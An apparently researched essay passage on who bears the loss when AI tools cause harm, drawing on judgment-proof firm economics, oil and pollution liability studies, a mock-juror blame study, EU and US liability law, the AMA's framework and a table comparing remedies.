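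The smaller company won't solve the problem by insuring itself either. If it skips the review, full cover would cost at least $100,000 a year, and $90,000 of that would pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell shows that a company that cares only about its average losses won't buy any cover, and that one that dislikes risk will buy it only if its assets are large enough. So the companies most likely to leave victims unpaid have the least reason to buy insurance.

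People with little money can still have other things to lose, though. Shavell points out that fear of prison can deter people whose assets are too small for damages to deter them. A lawyer with $20,000 in savings could lose her licence as well as her money.

### Less to lose, less care

The clearest evidence that companies take less care when they won't have to pay comes from industrial pollution. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court made it harder to make a parent company pay for cleaning up a toxic site when the subsidiary responsible couldn't. Courts in some parts of the country already limited parent companies' liability in this way, so the decision gave them new protection mainly in the other regions.

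Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used that difference to study plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants with the same parent or the same chemicals across the two kinds of region. In the five years after the decision, plants in the affected regions increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% relative to the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Output and employment didn't detectably change, so the extra pollution came from less care rather than more activity. The effects were concentrated in financially weaker subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory predicts, because a parent's protection matters only when its subsidiary can't pay.

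Texas tried the reverse, making small companies answer for more of the damage they might do. A 2001 law required oil and gas producers to post a bond, in effect insurance against environmental damage they couldn't pay for themselves. Of these producers, 60% had revenue below about $251,000 a year. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that most of the production that small firms gave up moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The next table, from the paper's online appendix, gives the share of established producers that left the industry in the year before the rule took effect and in the year it did.

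| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

After the law, departing firms left about three wells a month without an owner to plug them, down from about 16, and rule violations fell by about 23%. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers broke water protection rules less often after the law, while large drillers showed no meaningful change.

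The timing suggests that the bond requirement, rather than a bad year for oil, drove out small producers. The rule applied to each producer from the month of its next licence renewal, and the regulator assigned those months. Small firms' output fell by about 5% once their renewal came due, while renewals in the surrounding years had no measurable effect.

So in Texas the inability to pay had kept risky work with small firms, and removing it moved the work elsewhere. But the study doesn't show whether higher liability had pushed the work towards those firms in the first place.

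### Does the work move to smaller firms?

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tested this more directly. They studied hazards that make workers ill only years later, which give a large company both the motive and the time to avoid liability. It can outsource the dangerous work to a small company, which may no longer exist when the workers fall ill. They analysed the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked changes in liability rules to new small corporations in risky sectors. They estimated that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the whole economy by roughly 20%.

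That is a very large effect for one cause, and federal workplace safety regulation also expanded greatly in those years. The study measured the number of small firms, so it doesn't show how many more people fell ill.

Oil shipping is the main counterexample. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded in 1990 with a law that raised federal liability for spills and let states set their own rules, and 20 of the 23 coastal states put no limit on what a company could owe. Shipowners and others predicted that responsible companies would leave American waters to operators with rusty ships and no money.

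*Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) found the opposite in oil shipping. The major oil companies carried 28.8% of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States in 1989, 62.2% in 1990 and about 67% from 1992. The tonnage they carried also more than doubled between 1989 and 1990.

Brooks explains this with a model in which a large firm can do a dangerous job itself or hire a contractor that can't fully pay for an accident. If his figures are read as thousands of dollars, an accident causes $1 million of harm and the contractor has $500,000. The large firm takes care and has a 1% chance of an accident, while the contractor takes no care and has a 2% chance. Hiring the contractor saves money on care and leaves victims with part of the loss, but the large firm may have to pay whatever the contractor can't. The table gives the two firms' combined gain from contracting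 out.

| Chance that the large firm must pay the rest | Gain if harm is $1 million | Gain if harm is $2 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $7,000 | $17,000 |
| 30% | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 60% | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 80% | −$1,000 | −$7,000 |

Brooks's example doesn't support his conclusion that larger damages discourage contracting out whenever the large firm has any chance of paying. In the example, the contractor has twice as many accidents as the large firm would, so larger damages discourage contracting out only if the firm's chance of paying is above 50%. Below that, the firm expects to pay less by letting a careless contractor do the work than by doing it carefully itself. If the chance is 30%, for instance, doubling the harm doubles the gain from hiring the contractor.

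This helps explain the oil companies' response. Several states made the owner of the oil liable as well as the owner of the ship, and a company whose oil washed up on a beach would suffer no matter who had carried it. Chevron told Brooks that the best way to limit its risk was to manage the shipping itself.

The oil data should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the law passed in August 1990, so a doubling of the companies' share over that calendar year is surprisingly fast, although some companies may have reacted to the spill itself. Second, Brooks counts subsidiaries as part of the company, and many oil companies moved their ships into separate subsidiaries after the law passed, often under unrelated names. A subsidiary with few assets can leave victims unpaid just as an outside contractor can, and this kind of arrangement led to more pollution in Akey and Appel's study.

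*Accidents Waiting to Happen* reports that American states that made polluters strictly liable had fewer and less severe accidental toxic releases, once the analysis accounted for the possibility that a state's spills influence its choice of law. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but their number didn't necessarily grow. If that is right, strict liability can make an industry safer overall even when some risky work ends up with firms that can't pay for the harm they cause.

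### AI start-ups

An AI start-up can cause far more harm than it can pay for, because its number of customers can grow much faster than its assets. If a start-up with $1 million in assets sells a tool to 200 clinics, and a faulty update injures one patient at each of 20 clinics, causing $1 million of harm per injury, the start-up can pay for 5% of the harm.

A hospital that wants to avoid liability gains little by buying from an AI start-up that might go bankrupt. Patients can still sue the hospital, which would be the defendant with money if the start-up failed. Like an oil company whose name is on the cargo, the hospital has a reason to prefer a supplier that is careful and can pay damages.

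A large AI developer, by contrast, could stay out of medicine, license its model to start-ups that sell medical products, and collect fees while the start-ups face claims from injured patients. Whether this would protect the developer depends on how often courts would make it pay for a bankrupt start-up's mistakes, which is still unsettled. If courts would rarely do so, Brooks's example suggests that higher damages would make this arrangement more attractive.

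Liability could also discourage the developer from helping start-ups to be safe. Brooks describes a case in which a court treated the safety manuals Standard Oil had given an independent contractor as evidence that Standard Oil controlled the contractor's training and could be liable for the contractor's negligence. He also cites research finding that large petrochemical companies commonly left the safety training and supervision of contract workers to outside firms, even though the petrochemical companies were often better able to do it. An AI developer that tells a medical start-up how to test its product might worry that a court will treat the advice as evidence of control.

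All this reasoning comes from other industries, and the limited evidence on how AI companies behave doesn't clearly fit it. OpenAI sells a health care product to clinicians and its chatbot answers health questions directly, so one of the largest developers has not left risky work to smaller companies. Doctronic, the start-up renewing prescriptions in Utah, bought malpractice insurance. Under Shavell's theory, a company with few assets has little reason to do so unless someone requires it.

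The rapid growth in the number of AI start-ups isn't evidence either way, because investors would have funded many of them whatever the liability rules were. Researchers could run a better test by following Ringleb and Wiggins and checking whether small companies enter high-liability uses of AI, such as diagnosis, faster than low-liability ones, such as writing advertisements. They should also check whether large companies leave the high-liability uses at the same time.

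### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models so that anyone can run and modify them on their own computers. A hospital might use such a model to keep patients' records on its own machines, and a small firm might use one because it is free. But someone injured by a wrong answer may find nobody to sue except the operator, because the developer may be in another country and whoever modified the model may be anonymous.

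At present this makes little difference. Commercial vendors rarely promise accurate answers and cap what they owe their customers, so a firm that uses a commercial model bears nearly all of its own losses anyway. The difference would grow if the law made commercial vendors pay for more of those losses.

Suppose new liability adds $10,000 a year to the price of a commercial model, because the vendor now expects to pay $10,000 in claims for each clinic that uses it. A clinic could instead download an equally accurate model and take on the liability itself. If the clinic can pay its claims in full, it saves $10,000 on the price but expects to pay $10,000 to patients, so it has no reason to switch. If it can pay only a tenth of its claims, it still saves $10,000 but expects to pay only $1,000. Vendor liability would then push clinics that can't fully compensate their patients towards downloadable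 models.

This effect is predicted, not observed. Its size depends on how many clinics are both short of money and able to run their own model. Small practices often lack the technical staff to run one, and malpractice insurance lets most doctors pay more in damages than they could from their own assets.

### Asking a chatbot instead of a professional

Liability could also move AI use from professionals to their clients. If a doctor avoids AI because she fears a lawsuit, her patient can ask a chatbot the same question at home. Nobody can sue or discipline the patient for misdiagnosing herself. The patient bears almost all of the loss if the answer is wrong, so she has a strong reason to check it, but she lacks the training to do so.

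Someone who asks a chatbot instead of a doctor will find it harder to win a claim if the answer harms them, but the vendor usually has plenty of money to pay one. The vendor usually makes no promise about accuracy in its consumer terms. However, it also has no professional to blame, and Scott Winters's lawsuit against OpenAI will test how much that matters.

Whether this does harm depends on what people would have done otherwise. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a worrying symptom. Without it, 200 would have seen a doctor and 800 would have done nothing. If using the chatbot raises the risk of serious harm by one percentage point for the 200 and lowers it by half a percentage point for the 800, it causes two injuries and prevents four. The group as a whole is better off, but the two people it injures may never receive compensation.

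*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a finding that almost half of American adults had used a chatbot by June 2026, and people who represent themselves in court have taken to AI quickly. But this doesn't show how many people would otherwise have paid a professional, let alone that liability is why they didn't. Cost and waiting times are more obvious reasons.

Malpractice liability may push some people in rural areas towards chatbots for medical advice. Matsa found that caps on malpractice damages increased the number of doctors in rural areas, which suggests that liability had kept some doctors away. People with no doctor nearby may ask a chatbot instead. A researcher could test this by comparing how often people ask chatbots medical questions in similar rural areas with and without caps.

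### Blame without control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the human protects the system and the company behind it.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking away from the road, so there was some basis for blaming her. But Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, and had asked that one person to stay alert while the car did nearly all the driving.

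Ms. Dee, the nurse in the sepsis case, could be in a similar position if she missed an illness because her hospital had replaced her manual checks with an AI alert. She is fairly safe financially, because the hospital would probably pay for her negligence, but she alone would face discipline and damage to her reputation.

This kind of accountability doesn't push risky AI use towards Ms. Dee the way a lack of assets might attract it to a start-up. The hospital chooses the tool and the alert threshold, and she may not be free to refuse them. Making her more liable wouldn't prevent errors that only the hospital or the vendor could prevent, and if it let them pay less, they would have less reason to prevent those errors.

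### Where an AI's share of the blame goes

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, the November 2026 study that found mock jurors blaming AI, also examined how they reassigned that blame. Each of its 199 American participants judged two of four cases, which involved a faked kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They first divided the fault between the victim, the vendor (which the study calls the deployer), the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

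In the first round, 36% of participants who passed the study's checks gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One of them gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting business data and gave the vendor none, because the vendor "wasn't directly involved in the deletion." A vendor can therefore benefit when people think its product acts independently.

In the case of the leaked manuscript, three participants each began by assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the vendor, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table shows their second answers. The last two columns show what the victim would receive for a $100,000 loss if a court reduced her compensation by her share of the fault and each defendant paid only its own share.

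| Participant | Victim | Vendor | User | Paid to victim | Paid if the user has no money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Participant A moved all of the AI's share of the fault to the vendor. Participant B divided it among the vendor, the user and the victim in proportion to their existing shares. Participant C moved all of it to the user and the victim, along with part of the vendor's share.

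How common this is depends on what counts as a shift. Participants had blamed the AI in 97 of the 389 judgements that passed the checks. In 71 of these (73%), the vendor didn't absorb all of the AI's share, but that includes people like B, who only rescaled the numbers to add up to 100% again. A stricter measure counts only judgements like C's, which gave the victim or the user more than a proportional share. There were 26 of these out of 95 (27%), or about 7% of all 389 judgements. The study had no group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some participants may just have changed their minds.

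The results only partly fit the idea of a moral crumple zone, in which the person nearest the machine takes on the AI's blame. On the stricter measure, extra blame went to the user alone in 13 judgements, to the victim alone in 10 and to both in three, so victims took on extra blame nearly as often as users did.

The researchers propose joint and several liability for vendors and users who were careless with generative AI. Under this rule, the victim in the table could collect the full $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000 from the vendor if the user had no money. She would still lose money when jurors shift blame to her. The study also suggests that jurors would rarely invent fault to make a rich vendor pay, because participants who learned about rules like this one rarely changed their findings enough to affect who had to pay.

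In the weight-loss case, a man with kidney problems followed a diet plan that a friend had made for him with AI. The man had ignored advice to see a doctor, and the researchers wrote the case so that he deserved about half of the blame. When participants could not assign fault to the AI, they gave him an average of 64.3% of the fault. With that share, he would receive nothing in a state that denies compensation to anyone who bears at least half of it. If he had asked the chatbot himself, he would have been both the user and the victim, so any blame shifted from the AI to the user or the victim would have counted against him.

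## What happens when vendors have to carry more of the loss?

A vendor that has to pay for more of the harm its AI causes can make the product safer, raise the price, or stop selling it for the uses that attract lawsuits. There is little evidence yet on which of these options AI vendors will choose. In the older medical device industry, the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have found cases where liability encouraged new devices and others where it suppressed them.

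### Safer devices and missing materials

In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that US state limits on doctors' malpractice liability, such as caps on damages, were associated with fewer medical device patents. The drop was largest in the medical fields where patients are most likely to sue. A plausible reason is that a doctor who fears a lawsuit will pay more for a device that helps her avoid mistakes. When a cap makes her less worried, inventors have less to gain from developing one.

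The liability in that study fell on doctors, so the study suggests that making operators liable can improve what suppliers make. A law that protected doctors from claims over AI might make them less willing to pay for accurate AI. However, patents are a rough measure of safety, and Galasso and Luo found no clear effect on the number of highest- or lowest-quality patents.

Their second study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), concerns suppliers who faced the lawsuits themselves. Around 1990, many patients sued over faulty jaw and breast implants. Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek the Teflon. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patenting of new implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices, but patenting in polymers, the suppliers' own field,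 did not drop significantly. In 1998 Congress shielded companies from most such claims if they had only supplied materials or parts that met the agreed specification.

Liability improves a product when a safety measure costs the supplier less than it saves in claims. But the supplier will stay in the market only if its profit also covers the remaining claims. Suppose a medical AI tool leads to $300,000 of claims a year, and $50,000 of testing would reduce them to $100,000. The table compares what would happen if the law made the tool's seller pay all the claims with what would happen if it made the developer of the underlying model pay them. The figures are invented.

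| Yearly result for the company that pays the claims | Tool's seller | Model's developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit before testing and claims | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Profit without testing | $700,000 | −$280,000 |
| Profit with testing | $850,000 | −$130,000 |
| Best choice at current prices | Test and keep selling | Stop supplying the model |

Testing is equally effective in both columns. The developer leaves because it earns so little from this use, just as the material suppliers earned little from implants. It could instead charge the seller an extra $130,000, which the seller could easily afford now that it no longer pays the claims. That works if both companies can predict the claims reasonably well. DuPont's problem was harder, because lawsuits over a tiny part of its business could cost it far more than any implant maker would pay for Teflon.

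A developer of general-purpose AI models also sells to thousands of businesses and may earn little from any one of them. But it has much more control over the harm than DuPont had. DuPont sold a standard material, and Vitek decided to use it in jaw implants. An AI developer can test its model on medical questions, change how the model answers them and send the improved version to every customer. The 1998 shield is therefore a better precedent for a company that supplies computer chips or storage than for one that supplies the model.

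Even a vendor that stays in the market may change its product in an unhelpful way. If VitalSign's vendor had to pay for every missed case of sepsis but nothing for false alarms, it would want the tool to sound an alert at 10% instead of 25%. Mr. Park, at 18%, would then have had an alert, but so would many patients without sepsis, and nurses who spend their shift answering false alarms may start to ignore them. The hospital's staff have to deal with those alarms, so it has a reason to keep the higher threshold if the vendor lets it choose.

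### Europe's new product law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software and AI systems, as De Chiara and colleagues note. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. In Europe, a patient like Mr. Park would no longer have to argue that software is a product or prove that the vendor was careless. He would still need to show that the product was defective, and an 18% score for a patient who turned out to have sepsis may not be enough. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the vendor refuses. It can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and he shows that a defect is likely.

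The vendor can't use a contract to reduce what it owes an injured person. But its contract with the hospital may still require the hospital to reimburse the vendor, because that agreement only divides the cost between the two companies.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it doesn't help a company whose law firm used AI to draft a bad contract. European vendors will therefore carry more of the loss from errors in medicine, but hardly any more from errors in law or consulting. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such a model into a product it sells is responsible for the result, but if a clinic downloads the model and runs it directly, its patients may have no manufacturer to sue.

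A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people whose claims depend on showing fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A claimant would generally have had to show fault first, and courts could then have presumed that the fault caused what the AI did. Courts could have presumed the fault itself mainly when a defendant withheld evidence. The proposal was therefore narrower than the presumption of fault for AI operators that De Chiara and colleagues describe. Without the directive, a client suing a professional over an AI error must rely on ordinary national rules of proof.

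### When a vendor says that users can check

AI vendors tell customers in their contracts to check every output. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Google used a similar defence in a German court, arguing that users could check the AI summaries it shows with search results for themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. In June 2026 the court rejected that defence and held Google liable, treating the summaries as Google's own statements.

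The defence is particularly weak when the person harmed isn't the user. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing Google in Ontario because one of its summaries falsely identified him as a sex offender. He can't make strangers check what they read about him. But the German ruling may not help a hospital that sues its own vendor, because the hospital has agreed to verify the output and employs people trained to do it.

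Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for Google's summaries if it stands. About 10% of them contained mistakes in tests earlier in 2026, and he calculates that at this rate, more than five trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 wrong summaries every second. His figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but even if only one in 100 did, there would still be about 160 a second, and he says some would cause harm or be defamatory. He would welcome the ruling if it forced Google to make such errors extremely rare. Google could also respond by turning off summaries for searches about named people, which would protect people like MacIsaac without making the AI more accurate.

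American courts might reach a different result. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. De Chiara and colleagues say it is unclear whether this protection covers hallucinations. An AI model learns from other people's text, but it produces the false statement itself.

### The United States relies on existing law

The Trump administration has rejected new AI safeguards and says that existing liability law can make developers careful. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks support this approach. In October, after Anthropic disclosed a security breach, the administration's new AI task force warned that companies must report incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm".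 It didn't specify the consequences for companies that fail to do so.

A vendor can learn little from existing law about what it will owe. Legal experts told Eastland that current product liability and cybersecurity laws may be too weak, and that few precedents show how careful a developer must be or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are starting to hold AI companies responsible for how their systems behave, whether the companies designed, trained or deployed them. Both views can be right, because a court can accept that a vendor may be liable without deciding how much of the loss it should pay.

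In *Lowe v. Cerner*, one of the 51 decisions in Mello and Guha's review, the plaintiffs said that a drug-management program's confusing screen design had misled physicians. The court held that they had a viable claim, according to ACSH, an American science advocacy group. A screen that misleads doctors is a much more concrete defect than a risk score that is right on average. Existing law may therefore make vendors improve their screens and instructions well before it makes them improve their models' accuracy.

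Proving a case against a vendor is also hard because, as Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen points out in Medical Brief, the defendants may blame one another. Michelle Mello, who worked on a report with him, thinks courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues. She is probably right, but if the decisions take years, vendors will design several generations of products before they know the rules.

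According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, the law that replaced Colorado's AI Act in 2026 divides liability between developers and deployers by their relative fault. This rule applies only to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law in which a covered automated system materially influenced an important decision about someone. It could help an applicant whom an employer's software rejected because of her race, but not a patient who received the wrong dose because of a software error, unless the error was also discriminatory.

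### Two opposite federal bills

Two US Senate bills from 2025 would divide the loss in opposite ways. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield a developer from civil claims over its AI's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish how its model works, how well it performs and where it fails. The shield wouldn't cover recklessness or fraud. The professional would remain liable under the ordinary standard of care.

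The bill's rule is close to operator liability in the economic models, under which vendors don't invest in accuracy that buyers can't see. The required documents could help by showing buyers how reliable the system is. The case for the bill therefore depends on whether a solo lawyer, for example, can tell from a developer's technical report how often the model will get her kind of work wrong. She probably can't unless the developer has tested that kind of work.

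The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Operators would also be liable if they substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Vendors would carry more of the loss, and injured people would have a clearer claim against them. The bill provides much less guidance on when a professional should have caught an AI system's error.

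Any bill from this Congress lapses if it hasn't passed by early January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### The American Medical Association's plan

*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the AMA released a framework on 29 October 2026, building on earlier guidance about how organisations should govern clinical AI. The framework gives separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the healthcare organisations that deploy the tools. In November the AMA also called for state and federal laws that would protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The patient would claim against the vendor, and possibly the health system, instead of suing the physician for malpractice.

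The AMA also wants hospitals, insurers and technology companies to be responsible for harmful errors that result when they require doctors to use a particular AI product. This is the strongest part of the plan, because the organisation that imposes a tool can test it, replace it or give staff time to check it. A hospital might try to avoid the rule by making the tool optional on paper while scheduling so many patients that doctors couldn't manage without it. A court would need to look at doctors' workloads as well as the hospital's written policy.

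The AMA has held a version of this view for years. According to MedTech Dive, an earlier policy sought to make developers, not physicians, liable for errors involving autonomous AI. That policy is easier to defend because no doctor makes the decision when the AI is autonomous. The new proposal would also protect a doctor who reads an AI recommendation and decides to follow it.

Medical regulators have put more of the responsibility on doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license US physicians. Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the AMA, told Law360 that the federation's principles would make physicians solely liable for harm to patients. He preferred shared liability, with responsibility going to whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. Cohen was surprised by how much the federation emphasised physicians, and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability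 if they buy or introduce AI poorly.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI performs, because many systems are too opaque for a hospital to find their flaws. AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, has focused on regulation, urging the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This position affects the AMA's plan, though it isn't a direct answer to the AMA. If nobody monitors a tool after hospitals start using it, a court will find it harder to tell whether the tool or the doctor's use of it caused a bad outcome.

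Whether a doctor is protected depends on what using a tool "as intended" means. If it includes verifying everything, as OpenAI's terms for clinicians require, a doctor who missed an error may lose her protection when she needs it. Vendors could also write stricter instructions to limit what they owe. If a doctor could follow the AI without checking and remain protected, she would have less reason to look for obvious errors. A workable law would have to define a realistic check for each kind of tool, and the vendor shouldn't define it.

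Patients can also lose, because some who would have won a malpractice case will receive nothing unless the law also makes it easier to prove a claim against a vendor. The effect could be large if the shield also covered the employer. In the example of Mr. Park, Ms. Dee expected to pay only $500 towards his loss, but the hospital expected to pay $36,000, partly because it was responsible for her mistakes.

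### Who pays under each remedy?

Suppose an AI error at a small clinic causes $1,000,000 of harm to a patient who did nothing wrong. A jury puts 60% of the fault on the vendor and 40% on the clinic. The vendor is a start-up that can pay only $100,000, while the clinic has enough insurance to pay in full. The table shows who would bear the loss, ignoring legal costs and counting an insurer's payments as the policyholder's.

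| Rule | Vendor | Clinic | Patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each pays only its own share | $100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Patient can collect everything from either | $100,000 | $900,000 | $0 |
| Clinic owes nothing because it checked, and the vendor owes everything | $100,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Each pays its own share, and the vendor must carry $1,000,000 of insurance | $600,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
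| The same, but the clinic's contract indemnifies the vendor | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The **shared fault** rule in the first row resembles Colorado's approach to discrimination claims, if each company pays only its own share. Each defendant pays according to its own mistakes, so the clinic has a reason to avoid errors it can prevent and doesn't have to worry about the vendor's finances. The patient loses the most, because they bear the share of any defendant that can't pay. The rule also relies heavily on jurors dividing fault sensibly, but some mock jurors shifted the AI's share of the blame to the user or the victim.

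Under joint and several liability, the patient collects the whole $1,000,000 from the clinic, which then tries to recover $600,000 from the vendor but gets only $100,000. Patients gain the most from this rule and the clinic loses the most. Next time, the clinic will want to know whether its vendor has insurance, and it may avoid start-ups.

The rule can be harsh on a company that played only a small part in the harm. In an example from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a victim is 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss, one defendant is 98% at fault, and a richer defendant is 1% at fault. The richer defendant may have to pay $99,000. A large supplier can therefore end up paying for a bankrupt customer's mistakes, which could make AI developers wary of small medical companies. The childbirth evidence also counts against the rule, since preventable complications fell after states restricted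 it.

Some states use a compromise in which only a defendant with most of the fault may have to pay the other defendants' shares as well as its own. That protects minor suppliers, but it wouldn't help the patient in the table. The vendor has most of the fault and can't pay, and the clinic, at 40%, would owe only its own share.

De Chiara and colleagues mention another possibility, from Hay and Spier's 2005 model of products whose users harm other people. Making only the users liable works well if they can pay for all the harm and can see how safe the product is. If they can't pay in full, it may be better to make the manufacturer cover the shortfall. Applied to AI, this rule would still give the operator a reason to check, up to the limit of what it could pay, and would give the vendor a reason to avoid selling risky tools to uninsured operators. It would do little for the patient in the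 table, because the vendor in that case has no money.

**Protection for operators who check.** The third row is the conditional rule from De Chiara and colleagues' model. Doctors would gain most from it. It encourages operators to check, or at least to keep records of checking. A patient with a strong case against a careful clinic's vendor may find the vendor bankrupt, so the rule works much better alongside compulsory insurance. Vendors also lose, even when a better check by the clinic would have caught the product's failure.

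**Compulsory insurance.** The AMA wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. The fourth row of the table shows why, since the patient there recovers everything and the clinic pays only for its own mistakes. As with the bonds that Texas required from oil producers, the cost of insurance may drive out companies that could operate only because they would never pay for the harm they caused.

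Requiring vendors to carry adequate insurance could raise prices. Suppose a start-up sells a tool to 200 clinics, and a single faulty update could injure one patient at each of 20 clinics, causing $20 million of harm. If that has a 1% chance of happening each year, full cover would cost at least $200,000 a year, or $1,000 per clinic. Without insurance, a start-up with $1 million in assets can lose only that much, so it expects to pay $10,000 a year, or $50 per clinic. Requiring full cover could therefore raise the tool's price by about $950 a year for each clinic. Patients and clinics were already bearing this risk, so the increase isn't a new cost to society, but some start-ups will lose their customers and larger vendors will benefit. If insurers charge every vendor the same price, the requirement will compensate more patients without making the products safer.

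**Disclosure of error rates.** Disclosure affects which tools clinics buy, how much they check and how jurors see a doctor who overrode the AI, but it changes none of the rows directly. It helps vendors of accurate tools and hurts vendors of poor ones. It also seems to help doctors, since mock jurors were more forgiving of radiologists once they knew how often the AI was wrong. Some patients would lose cases they might otherwise have won.

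A single accuracy figure can mislead, though. A tool that is 98% accurate for 90% of patients and 70% accurate for the rest is about 95% accurate overall, but a clinic that mostly treats the second group needs to know the 70% figure. A vendor can also test its tool on easy cases, so disclosure is much more useful if someone else runs the tests or the vendor has to report errors after it sells the product. The RISE Act and the AMA's plan both require disclosure, but the RISE Act would give vendors immunity in return, while the AMA wants them to remain liable.

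**Limits on indemnity clauses.** The last row shows how a contract can cancel the other reforms. The jury found the vendor 60% at fault and the law made it buy insurance, yet the clinic still pays the whole bill because it agreed in the contract to cover the vendor's share. The vendor then has little reason to fix the error. Bruce reports that the AMA's framework targets these clauses.

Mello advises hospitals to negotiate with AI vendors because she thinks buyers currently have the stronger position. She recommends asking for an indemnity, proof of adequate insurance, and an agreement that the disclaimers in the vendor's terms of service won't apply. A large hospital chain might get all three, but a clinic that clicks to accept standard terms can't negotiate, so small operators would gain most from a legal limit on such disclaimers.

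A complete ban on indemnities would go too far. If a clinic ignores clear instructions and a patient sues the vendor, it is reasonable for the clinic to reimburse the vendor for the harm the clinic caused. A narrower law could stop vendors from passing on the share of the loss caused by their own mistakes. Vendors would probably recover some of that cost by raising prices for all their customers, including the ones who check carefully. But a vendor that reduced its errors would keep the savings, which it can't do when its customers have promised to pay for those errors.
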